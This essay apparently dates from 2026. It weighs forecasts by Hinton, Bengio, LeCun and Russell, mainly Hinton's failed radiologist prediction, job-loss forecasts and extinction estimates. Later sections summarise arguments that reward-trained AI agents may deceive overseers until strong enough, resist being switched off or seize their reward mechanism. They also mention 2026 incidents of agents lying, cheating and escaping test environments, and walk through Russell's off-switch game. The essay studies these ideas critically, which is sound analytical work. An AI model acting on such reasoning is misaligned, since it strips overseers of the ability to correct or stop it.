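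In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the panel's median expert expected rapid progress to raise economic growth in rich countries from about 2% a year to 5% in 2050. Forecasters expected life satisfaction to hardly change. Critics complain of trespassing over claims like these, and nobody will be able to score them for decades.

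### Technical progress and social effects

More recent evidence supports the view that AI experts have an edge in forecasting AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. AI company leaders overestimated it only slightly, despite having the most obvious reason to exaggerate.

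Forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own well-known scenario, in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey whose median forecasts were nearly exact on a test of very hard mathematics and 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking. Well-informed people can evidently forecast technical progress reasonably well over a year or so.

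There is much less evidence about forecasts of social effects. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, underestimated progress on benchmarks but slightly overestimated economic indicators, although the second error was small enough to be chance. So even if AI is improving faster than expected, its economic effects may not be arriving sooner than expected.

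Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, makes a similar point about *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo's technical predictions mostly held up. He expected chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves while they reason, and then teams of AI agents. His predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly failed. Nardo thinks that extending a trend line works well for AI capabilities but badly for politics, where it may not apply or may give the wrong answer. Kokotajlo is only one forecaster and trained as a philosopher, so his record is weak evidence about computer scientists, but it does show that someone can forecast AI capabilities well and still be wrong about society.

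In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on the institute's benchmark of real-world forecasting questions. But the comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024, so it becomes less reliable over time.

There is modest evidence that AI experts forecast technical progress better than superforecasters. It comes from a few benchmarks over a few years, and superforecasters may since have caught up. AI experts have no demonstrated edge on social outcomes, but no study seems to have scored AI scientists against economists or political scientists on settled questions about AI's effects on jobs, laws or war. Hinton and his colleagues might therefore be better or worse at such questions than their critics suppose. A partial test will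 come in 2030, when the 2022 tournament's questions about labour force participation in rich countries can be scored.

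## Hinton's forecasts about radiologists, jobs and accidents

AI scientists have rarely made forecasts about society that anyone could check. Hinton made one in 2016 about radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans. He said it would come true within five years, or perhaps ten, and both dates have now arrived.

### What he said in 2016

At a Toronto conference, which the podcast Data Skeptic identifies as Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but has not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Wachter's *Premature Autopsy* quotes him as adding that "we've got plenty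 of radiologists already".

Hinton now remembers his remark about radiologists as "just a lecture at a hospital" and not a public statement. But a video shows him saying it at the conference, and he repeated it to the New Yorker. In the magazine's 2017 article, as quoted in a forum post on the radiology website AuntMinnie, he says he also told a hospital audience and that it "did not go down too well".

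The economist Joshua Gans, who was at the conference, recalls that Hinton was extraordinarily confident and that neither of the other AI pioneers on stage, Bengio and Rich Sutton, objected. Sutton nods in the video, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*.

Gans thinks Hinton had the expertise to predict that AI would take over diagnosis from images, but that his advice to stop training radiologists depended on many things he knew little about. The advice assumes that hospitals would soon have no use for radiologists, which does not follow from the prediction that software would read images better.

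Hinton's advice would have been sensible if his claim about the occupation had been right. American radiologists train for ten or eleven years after college, according to The New Republic, so a student who started in 2016 would have finished at about the end of his longer deadline. But the long training also makes the advice dangerous if it is wrong, because a country that stopped training radiologists would need a decade to replace the missing ones.

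### How well software reads scans

Hinton's technical claim quickly came partly true. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a model released in 2017 that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of certified radiologists. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology*. The article also credits Hinton with foreseeing software that matches or exceeds doctors' performance.

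However, most of these programs look for one problem in one kind of image. A radiologist examining an abdominal scan of a patient with unexplained weight loss has to look for hundreds of diseases. Wachter describes a fracture detector that found a break in one forearm bone but missed a break an inch away in the other, because its makers had not trained it on that bone.

Programs can also lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy on scans from hospitals that didn't supply their training data. Neural networks often do worse on data unlike their training examples, and Hinton was as well placed as anyone to expect this, so part of his mistake was about his own field.

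Another part came from not knowing the history of radiology. Hospitals had learned before 2016 that accurate software does not always make doctors more accurate. The FDA approved an early kind of computer aid for reading mammograms in 1998, and by 2010 American clinicians used it on about 74% of them. Mousa cites a study of 43 clinics, seven of which adopted such software. Doctors at those seven did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer than before. Anyone who had studied the field could have known this, and Ballantyne says trespassers lack this sort of evidence.

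Newer tools do better. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, which Wachter dates to 2023, radiologists working with AI found 20% more cancers than those without it, and their workload fell by 44%. But at least one radiologist still signed off on every scan.

### Why radiologists still have jobs

Christoph Herpfer, an economist who studies the market for doctors, estimates that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). The Mayo Clinic went from about 260 radiologists to more than 400 while adopting over 250 AI models. In May 2026 a recruiting company counted 7,469 radiology vacancies, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days.

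Radiologists are also well paid. One survey put their average pay in 2025 at $571,000 and another at $520,000. The second figure is 48% higher than in 2015, though inflation accounts for much of the increase.

Some of the evidence that journalists cite against Hinton is irrelevant. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, contrasts Hinton's forecast with a shortage of 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area, but technologists operate the scanners and do not interpret the images.

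Radiologists kept their jobs partly because reading scans is only part of their work. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, they spent 36% of their time reading scans and the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. One reader of Mousa's article objects that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read, so the figure may be too low for the profession as a whole.

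Demand also rose as scans became quicker. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists became 98% more productive on CT scans within a year. Similar changes elsewhere did not put radiologists out of work. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per insured American rose by 60%, because doctors order more scans when results come back sooner.

For a rough estimate, suppose reading takes 36% of a radiologist's time, the other work grows in step with the number of scans, and AI halves reading time. Each scan then takes 0.18 + 0.64 = 0.82 of the time it took before, so 22% more scans would keep the same number of radiologists busy. Even if AI did all the reading, 56% more scans would be enough. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because Americans were getting older and more had health insurance. If AI halved reading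 time for radiologists who only read scans, it would take twice as many scans to keep them all busy.

Laws and insurance contracts protect the profession too. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final interpretation. Malpractice insurers are reluctant to cover diagnoses that software makes alone, because one fault could harm thousands of patients. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says the hospitals could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* quotes him and disagrees. If Katz is right, rules are preserving some jobs that software could do.

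Someone outside computer science could have made the same mistake. In the same year an oncologist predicted in the New England Journal of Medicine that machines would displace much of radiologists' work. Gans found Hinton's argument compelling when he heard it, but changed his mind after he and his co-authors researched radiologists' work for their book *Prediction Machines*. They concluded that people would keep several roles, such as choosing which images to take and overruling the software, though they did not promise that radiologists would fill them.

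The forecast may have done some harm by putting medical students off radiology. In 2020, graduates of US medical schools filled only 41% of US radiology training places, and Wachter says students had come to see the career as too risky. By 2024 the number choosing it had nearly doubled. A trainee radiologist writing in The New Republic knows a few people who picked other careers because of such predictions. Hinton was one of several people making them, so nobody can say how many students he put off.

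### Whether his concession rescues the forecast

In May 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he now expects a combination of AI and a radiologist to interpret most medical images. Stempniak's *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* adds that Hinton expects this to make radiologists much more efficient.

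Hinton probably meant more than image analysis. He compared radiologists themselves to the coyote, and his advice to stop training people makes sense only if their jobs are going to disappear. He was right about where software was heading, but the number of radiologists has so far risen.

The timing also matters more than Hinton suggests. A 22-year-old who began medical school in 2016 could expect to work into the 2050s. Wachter thinks the country may need fewer radiologists, but only after several decades. If he is right, the advice was still bad for most of the students who heard it. Without a date, the forecast is also very hard to refute, though The New Republic reports that in 2023 Hinton set a new one, predicting that deep learning would match radiologists within another 10 or 15 years.

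Hinton was more candid a year later, in a podcast interview with Big Technology, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He called the forecast bad and said he had been "way early because I didn't understand enough". He had not realized that quicker and cheaper reading would lead to more scans. He had also known too little about the job, because his idea of a radiologist came from one former student, who "didn't particularly like people" and had found a post where he only interpreted scans.

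This is almost exactly what Ballantyne means by trespassing, and few experts admit it so plainly. Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but when the interviewer asked whether there would then be more radiologists or fewer, he said he did not know for sure. He would not have advised people in 2016 to stop training radiologists if he had said the same then.

### Unemployment

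Hinton still makes forecasts about jobs. In December 2025 he predicted that AI would gain the ability to "replace many other jobs" during 2026 (Ma, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get even better*). The prediction concerns what AI can do, so steady employment at the end of 2026 would not prove it wrong. It leaves largely open whether employers will dismiss people, which is where his reasoning about radiologists failed.

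Fortune (2025) also reports Hinton saying that big companies are "betting on it causing massive job replacement by AI", because replacing workers with something cheaper is the obvious way to profit from their investments. He knows that some economists point to earlier technologies that created jobs as well as destroying them, but he reasonably doubts that AI will do the same. Still, companies have lost large bets before, so the size of this one only shows what executives hope will happen.

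By June 2026 Hinton had adopted the economic idea of elastic demand, which means that people buy much more of something when it gets cheaper. He said in the Big Technology interview that what happens to an occupation depends on whether demand for its work is elastic. Demand for scans is elastic, but he thinks demand for call centres is not, since customers won't complain about their bills much more often just because their calls are cheaper to answer. He therefore expects AI to replace all call-centre workers.

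The distinction is sound and improves on his reasoning in 2016. But his interviewer cited people who build AI for customer service, who say that software now handles the simple requests, so staff have longer conversations that can be worth more to the business. These people have a product to sell, but Hinton may again be judging an occupation by its simplest task.

Herpfer is more optimistic about employment in general. He says that spreadsheets took over routine calculation and accountants moved into advisory work, although people in the 1990s expected the software to wipe them out. He thinks most jobs are "probably going to be reasonably safe" in the medium run, provided that AI does not reach general intelligence. Whether it will is largely a question for computer scientists, so an economist who repeated the reassurance without the condition would be trespassing on Hinton's field.

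Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine and argues that if even a job so exposed to AI has survived, other workers should worry less. But the comparison works only if other workers are in a similar position. The law requires a licensed person to sign off radiologists' work, and most workers have no such protection. The reader who questioned Mousa's time figures makes a similar point about software developers. Most of the tools that radiologists faced could also do only one thing, whereas newer AI systems can do many.

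Evidence from other industries is mixed. Machines make 94% of content moderation decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram, according to Mousa, so software can take over most of a task when nobody requires a human to approve each decision. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Snap and Block have cited AI as a reason for laying off thousands of employees. These announcements are weak evidence, because a company may prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Comparing employment in occupations exposed to AI with employment in similar occupations that are not would be more informative.

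Even Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has softened his forecast about jobs. He had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, but more recently he has argued that AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work.

### Where the 10% to 20% comes from

In a June 2025 podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Hinton explained his estimate that AI has a 10% to 20% chance of wiping out humanity. He said that nobody knows how to estimate the probability. He described LeCun as believing that people will always stay in control, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as certain that superhuman AI would kill everyone. He called both positions extreme and said he would bet on something in between. He said his own figure was "just gut", based on his view that people are still building these systems and are ingenious enough that they may find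 a way to make them harmless.

It is sensible to take other people's views into account, but two extreme views don't by themselves justify a figure of 10% or 20%. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction at 1% and another at 99%. The ordinary average is 50%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 10%. But the geometric mean of their chances of survival, 99% and 1%, is also about 10%, which would put extinction at about 90%. Hinton did no such calculation, and his figure seems to rest mostly on his hope that researchers will succeed, which is partly a forecast about money, effort and politics.

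Hinton has a more technical reason for thinking that AI could surpass people. He says he was slow to recognize this danger, which others had seen 20 years earlier. He changed his mind when he realized that digital systems can share what they learn far better than brains can, because people have to put their knowledge into sentences. This is well within his expertise and is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't show how likely such systems are to kill us.

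Hinton has also warned of extinction without giving a number. Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, asked him in November 2026 whether AI might exterminate mankind. He replied that there was "a significant chance of that", and that people could still do a lot to prevent it but were not putting in nearly enough effort. This wording suits a gut feeling better than a range of percentages does.

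### An AI "Chernobyl" by the end of 2027

That same month Hinton made a much more specific forecast, telling the Guardian that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl." Landymore (2026) explains in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* that Hinton did not necessarily mean a nuclear accident. He was imagining AI systems, acting alone or directed by malicious people, attacking power generation, causing "a massive brownout" and bringing down the world financial system or power grids for a long time. In this scenario, humanity could recover, but world leaders would "sit up and take notice".

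In the 2025 podcast interview, Hinton said he had spread his own and his children's money across three Canadian banks in case a cyberattack brought one of them down. This is good evidence that he believes in this kind of danger, but not that his forecasts are accurate.

The forecast has a deadline, the end of 2027, but it needs a clearer test. A fair test might require a power failure that affects at least ten million people for several days, or shuts down a major country's payment system or stock exchange for a day. Investigators would also have to find that AI carried out a substantial part of the attack. A blackout caused by hackers who had only used a chatbot to write a deceptive email would not count. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would fail the test because it did not cut off anyone's power.

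Hinton did not give a probability, but "we'll see" sounds close to certain. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was much less sure about a comparable event. It gave a 62% chance of a deadly or very costly AI disaster by 2050, which would imply about a 5% chance between November 2026 and the end of 2027 if the risk were the same every year. The two events are not identical, the risk may well be higher in some years than others, and the panel answered before the attack on Hugging Face. But Hinton would still need strong reasons to be nearly certain.

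Hinton knows a good deal about how capable AI agents are becoming, which is one part of the question. Power engineers know more than he does about how hard it is to keep a grid down for days, and central banks know more about what would happen to payments.

### Huang's attack and the weight of one miss

Constantin reports that Jensen Huang said of Hinton, on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast in September 2026, "All of his predictions have been wrong" and "Enough predictions." Taken literally, the first remark is false, because Hinton spent decades predicting that neural networks would work. Huang should know this better than most people, since Nvidia makes its fortune from chips that run such networks. He has a better case on radiology, where he complains that the pessimists confused reading scans with the whole job.

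Hinton replied in October that he was not predicting anything specific. That is a fair defence of his warnings about extinction, but not of the radiology forecast, in which he gave a date and told people what to do, or of the "Chernobyl" forecast, which the Guardian published three weeks after his reply.

A single wrong forecast can be quite strong evidence about someone's confidence. Suppose we think it equally likely that 90% of the things Hinton calls obvious turn out true, or that only 50% do. A miss is five times as likely if the figure is 50%, so after seeing one we should put the chance of that at about 83%. This calculation somewhat overstates the effect, because people remember the radiology forecast for being so wrong and have forgotten many of his others, which may have been better.

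Hinton's mistake about radiologists counts most against his forecasts about jobs, because there too he has to predict what employers will do from what software can do. It counts less against his warnings about attacks. Radiologists kept their jobs partly because regulators, insurers and hospitals were slow to let software replace them. Criminals who use AI to attack a power station don't need regulators' approval, and neither does an AI system that has escaped its makers' control. But intelligence alone will not be enough to keep a power grid down for days or give a machine control over humanity, just as skill at reading scans was not enough to replace radiologists.

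## What Bengio, LeCun and Russell claim beyond computer science

Hinton calls his estimate of the risk a gut feeling. Bengio and Russell have published arguments that readers can examine step by step, and LeCun has published an argument for the opposite conclusion. These arguments all start from computer science and end with claims about companies, governments or human nature.

### Bengio on how people could lose control

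Bengio's argument is about agents, AI systems that make plans and act on them to achieve goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) begins with how companies train them. A model first learns to imitate human writing, then learns by trial and error as training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Neither method lets developers set the model's goals directly. Developers may reward the wrong thing, because a rule about acceptable behaviour can have loopholes, just as a law can. The model may also learn a goal that produces the right behaviour in training and different behaviour afterwards.

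As in Carlsmith's argument, an agent with almost any goal would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, and to behave well until it was strong enough to succeed. It could act without robots by paying people, winning over political leaders or hacking infrastructure. In the extreme case, killing everyone would guarantee that nobody could switch it off.

These steps are close to Bengio's and his co-authors' research. Michael Cohen, for example, had already shown with other colleagues that if an agent can seize the mechanism that issues its rewards, it gets the most reward by doing so and then protecting itself. The result describes an agent that maximizes reward perfectly. Today's models only approximate such an agent, and how closely is an open technical question.

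In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, posted in September 2026, Bengio offers his explanations of that year's security incidents as hypotheses. He says that words such as "seek" are shorthand for a mechanism, and concludes that misbehaviour "could" become more severe as AI improves.

Bengio and colleagues go beyond computer science when they explain why humans and a powerful AI system would not simply make a deal. They argue that deals last only while neither side can be sure of winning, as between two countries with nuclear weapons. They also compare AI to an invasive species that outcompetes native ones. Ecologists could add that most introduced species do little harm. By one rough rule of thumb, a tenth of those that reach the wild establish themselves, and a tenth of those become pests. The paper compares AI only to invaders with large advantages over native species,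 but the dispute is about whether AI will have such advantages over people.

Bengio made a narrower claim at a meeting at UN headquarters in September 2026. According to *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026), he said that serious risks require an AI system with a badly chosen goal, enough capability to pursue it and surroundings that let it act. If capabilities keep growing and nobody solves alignment, he said, it is "almost certain" that some AI systems will get through our defences. Ballantyne recommends this conditional form. Computer scientists can judge most of the link between the condition and the conclusion, but not all of it, because Bengio adds that an AI system might get past the defences by persuading somebody to help.

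The 2025 paper gives no probability of catastrophe, which it describes as very hard to establish. It appeals instead to the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that people should be cautious about activities that might do extreme harm, even when nobody knows how likely the harm is. Some legal scholars, notably Cass Sunstein, object that strong versions of the principle forbid every option, because holding back carries risks too. Delaying AI could delay new medicines, for instance. Bengio and colleagues ask only for careful evaluation before anyone takes the risk, which is easier to defend. But they also cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%, and they say their own arguments support this. Those arguments describe how a disaster could happen but do not support any particular number.

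### Bengio on races and treaties

Bengio and colleagues also argue that companies and countries are racing to build dangerous agents. They compare this to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union risked nuclear war for a strategic advantage. But the crisis is an equally good example of rivals stepping back. It ended within two weeks, after the Soviets agreed to withdraw their missiles from Cuba and the Americans promised not to invade and secretly agreed to remove missiles from Turkey.

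According to the paper, game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choices) shows that global coordination is "the only solution" to such races. That is too strong, as a simple example shows. Suppose two rival companies must each choose whether to be careful or to race, and that one of them values the results as follows:

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 3 | 0 |
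| Company races | 4 | 1 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both were careful. Suppose a government imposes fines or insurance premiums that lower the value of racing by 2. Racing is then worth 2 or −1, depending on the rival's choice, and being careful is better either way. A country could do this to the companies within its borders without a treaty.

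Bengio himself recommends something similar. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* (23 September 2026), he asked governments to license the most advanced AI as they license medicines, aircraft and nuclear power, and to require developers to carry liability insurance. The paper's conclusion is more plausible for races between countries, because no higher government can collect the fines. Even then, rivals who deal with each other for years sometimes hold back without a treaty, since each can punish the other later. That threat would not work if the winner of an AI race became too powerful to punish.

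The speech also describes the race differently. The paper emphasizes the pressures that keep companies racing, while in the speech Bengio says the race is "not a law of nature" and that companies which claim they would slow down if they could are able to do so. Both descriptions fit the table, where a company can always choose to be careful but loses by doing so. How much a real company would lose depends on its investors, customers and competitors, and people who study business have better evidence on that than Bengio does.

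He named three global threats in the speech: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He is least qualified to assess concentration of power, and he said little about how AI would cause it beyond observing that a small group in a few countries is making the decisions. The speech was also less cautious than the post he had published twelve days earlier. He told the Council that the dangers are "real and imminent", although he added that the future is uncertain and debated. His language seems to have become firmer as he moved from explaining models to advising governments, where he has less expertise. This may be partly because a speech to diplomats has little room for hypotheses.

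The Council's response showed how hard an agreement would be. The United States rejected international controls on AI and China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an essay for the newsletter Transformer, Bengio writes that he does not expect sufficient regulation in time. He recalls the American plan of 1946 to put atomic weapons under international control, which collapsed within a year and so supports his pessimism better than his proposal.

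### Why Bengio changed his mind, and whom he works with

In the same essay, Bengio says he played down colleagues' warnings for a long time because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm, which he calls motivated reasoning. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, he concluded that AI was much more advanced than he had assumed and that nobody knew how to control what was coming. The evidence that changed his mind was therefore mainly technical, and he does not mention learning anything new about treaties or arms races.

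Bengio gave up a comfortable belief and explained why he had held it, which counts in his favour. He could still be prone to motivated reasoning now, because he is judging his own project. His non-profit, LawZero, has received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times, and he says it has a plan to secure billions more. He may well be right that AI can stay under human control, and he writes in the essay that he has never been more confident of it, but in the same essay he urges researchers to leave the leading AI companies and says that LawZero needs people.

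Bengio also writes with people from other fields. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, has 25 authors. Most are computer scientists, including Hinton and Russell, but they also include the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the public policy scholar Lan Xue. They ask companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and governments to create regulators that can act quickly.

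This is roughly the easement that Ballantyne proposes, in which a specialist from the other field checks an outsider's claims. Hadfield can tell Bengio whether a licensing scheme resembles any that has worked. But readers of a paper with 25 authors cannot tell who vouches for which sentence, and people who thought the risk negligible are unlikely to have signed it. Bengio also co-chairs the UN's independent scientific panel on AI, as Dakota Free Press' *Computer Scientists to Security Council* (2026) notes, and chairs the International AI Safety Report, so he probably hears more from social scientists than most people in his field do.

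### LeCun on whether machines would want power

LeCun thinks that fears of AI taking over confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American that humans want to dominate because they evolved as a social species, in which rank helped individuals survive and reproduce. A machine has no such history, they argued, so it would not want to dominate unless somebody built that wish in. LeCun has also remarked that the cleverest people are rarely the ones who seek power.

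Most of LeCun's argument is evolutionary biology and psychology, and he sensibly wrote the essay with a neuroscientist. His remark about clever people is weaker, because humans now control the fate of gorillas even though few ever wanted to dominate them.

The essay also does not answer Bengio's argument that an agent would resist being switched off, whatever its goal, because being off would prevent it from achieving that goal. Russell made this point in a Facebook discussion of the essay. He said that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee would disable a person who might switch it off, even without hatred or a survival instinct. LeCun answered that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, and that engineers could add more if it misbehaved.

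That reply is partly within LeCun's field. He has proposed AI systems that would choose actions by searching for ones that achieve a goal and satisfy safety rules their designers build in. He and Bengio disagree about whether designers can write rules without dangerous loopholes, which is a technical question. But the reply also depends on engineers being competent and companies letting them take the time they need.

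LeCun's own account of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives reasons to doubt this. He told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He called Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "deluded", and said that "paranoia" leads some staff at AI laboratories to make poor decisions. If he is right, some of the people he relies on to correct problems lack the knowledge or judgment to do so.

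LeCun and Bengio even disagree about what the agents did. Bengio told the Security Council that agents had acted "against instructions", while LeCun says they did exactly what people had asked. Both could be partly right if the operators asked for a good result on a test and the agents got it by means nobody wanted. Records of the agents' instructions and actions could settle most of this disagreement, and both men are qualified to read them.

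LeCun does not seem to have revised his view of the danger since 2019, although AI agents have since become common and some have escaped from their test environments. Keeping the same opinion can be reasonable if these events do not bear on the reasons for it. LeCun says the incidents came from bad design. His position would be easier to assess if he said what kind of incident would worry him.

### LeCun on open models

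LeCun has argued for years that companies should release powerful models openly. *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, a French article on his quarrel with Amodei, contrasts this approach with Amodei's preference for strict regulation. LeCun's political argument is that AI assistants will soon supply most of what people read and learn. He argues that a few companies would have too much influence over public opinion if they owned all the assistants, so a democracy needs many assistants just as it needs many newspapers.

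LeCun knows how open release affects research by letting other scientists test a model and build on it. But he has no special knowledge of how news sources affect democracy, which political scientists and media scholars study. They might point out that many outlets can have one owner, or that audiences may choose assistants that flatter their opinions. Training a leading model also costs so much that many seemingly different assistants could be adapted from the same few open models. None of this shows that LeCun is wrong, and Bengio shares his worry about concentrated power.

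LeCun wants to spread the technology, while Bengio wants the opposite, for governments to license it, which might protect the largest companies from competitors who cannot afford the paperwork. Russell warns that open-weight models could soon be as dangerous as weapons in billions of hands. Choosing among these policies means comparing the danger of misuse with the danger of monopoly. LeCun used to work for Meta, which released its models openly and had a commercial interest in doing so, though he seems to believe in the policy sincerely.

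### LeCun's advice to ask economists

In April 2026 LeCun responded to Amodei's warning about entry-level white-collar jobs. Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* (2026) quotes his post on X telling people not to listen on this topic to Amodei, OpenAI chief Sam Altman, Bengio, Hinton "or me", but to "listen to economists who have spent their career studying this". In another post, he wrote that he loved Hinton but that Hinton understood the effects of technology on the labour market even less than Amodei did.

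LeCun plainly states the norm against epistemic trespassing and applies it to himself. He also names five economists to ask, and *Dario Is Wrong*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, lists them as Philippe Aghion, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daron Acemoglu, Andrew McAfee and David Autor.

LeCun soon stopped following his own advice. In the same exchange he wrote that technological progress had never caused long-term mass unemployment and that AI was "just another technological revolution". In May he told Axios (*AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026) that the effect of AI on labour was a matter for economists, but in the same interview he called the idea that AI would erase 20% of jobs "ridiculously stupid". He also said that everyone would become a boss of AI agents and advised students to choose physics or electrical engineering. One of his reasons was that new technologies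 historically take 15 years to deliver their promised gains in productivity. Even if that is correct, a delay does not show that the effects will be mild.

In July, two of the economists on his list publicly backed a statement called "We Must Act Now". Brynjolfsson helped to organize it with Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), and Acemoglu signed it. The MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) reports that the centre's co-directors signed, so Autor, who has been a co-director since it opened, very probably did too. The statement, reproduced in full in Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet*, says that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time, and that the risks include "large-scale job displacement".

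LeCun told Axios there was "nothing qualitatively different" between this technological revolution and earlier ones. At least two of the economists he recommended now think this one could be different in kind. He spoke before the statement appeared, so he was not ignoring it, but he claimed to know something that those economists regard as uncertain.

The economists did not endorse Amodei's forecast either. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see* emphasizes that the statement is not a set of predictions, and that Acemoglu still doubts AI will move as fast as its promoters claim. Fortune (2026) adds that he has called much of the discussion of AI and productivity "brainless", though recent advances have made him more worried about near-term disruption. Platformer cites a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists in which eight expected no net change in the number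 of jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth. So 11 of the 16 agreed with LeCun at least in expecting no net loss of jobs.

The data are also mixed. Platformer reports that the Yale Budget Lab found no connection between AI use and changes in employment. Stanford researchers found that early-career jobs shrank by 2.7% during the year while jobs for workers aged 35 to 40 grew by 1.6%. That pattern fits the idea that AI is replacing junior staff, but higher interest rates and earlier overhiring could have contributed. An economist would therefore have good reason to avoid words like "ridiculously stupid".

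Bengio, by contrast, signed the economists' statement on the same subject (Hemmadi, 2026), which was cautious and organized by specialists in the labour market. The more than 200 signatories also included executives of AI companies, so his signature shows only that he agreed with the statement, not that he had studied the evidence.

LeCun says he is not worried at all about extinction, and he does not tell people to discount his opinion and ask somebody else, as he does on employment. He could fairly reply that catastrophe, unlike employment, has no established experts to ask, but that would not justify the part of his reassurance that depends on how companies and governments will behave.

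LeCun is quick to judge the motives of people who study AI risk. He told Forlini that many of them "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism. He told Axios to ignore company heads because they profit from making their products sound powerful. But he is himself executive chairman of AMI Labs, which is building an alternative to today's models. If commercial interest is a reason to doubt Amodei's warnings, the same reasoning applies to some extent to LeCun's reassurance.

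LeCun has also made a claim about psychology, telling Axios that a small proportion of high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. This may be true, but it would take a study of teenagers to show how many are depressed and whether reading about AI is the cause.

### Russell on machines with the wrong objective

Russell's central claim is that computer scientists have been wrong to build AI by giving a machine a fixed objective and making it as good as possible at achieving it. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he compares this to King Midas's wish that everything he touched turn to gold, which left him unable to eat. Russell argues that people cannot state everything they care about, so the objective will leave something out, and a capable machine that is certain of its objective will have no reason to let anyone correct it.

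Russell proposes that machines should aim to satisfy human preferences, remain uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from what people do. He and three colleagues analysed a simple case in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot has a plan that is either good or bad for a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose a good plan is worth 50 to the person and a bad one −100, and the robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the plan is good. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 5 on average. If the robot waits and the person always decides correctly, only a good plan will go ahead, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 50 = 35 on average. The robot does better by leaving the off switch alone, because the person knows whether the plan is good and the robot does not. The table shows how the results change as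 the robot becomes more certain, and if the person decides correctly only 90% of the time.

| Robot's belief that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait, person always right | Wait, person right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5 | 35 | 28.5 |
| 95% | 42.5 | 47.5 | 42.25 |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 45 |

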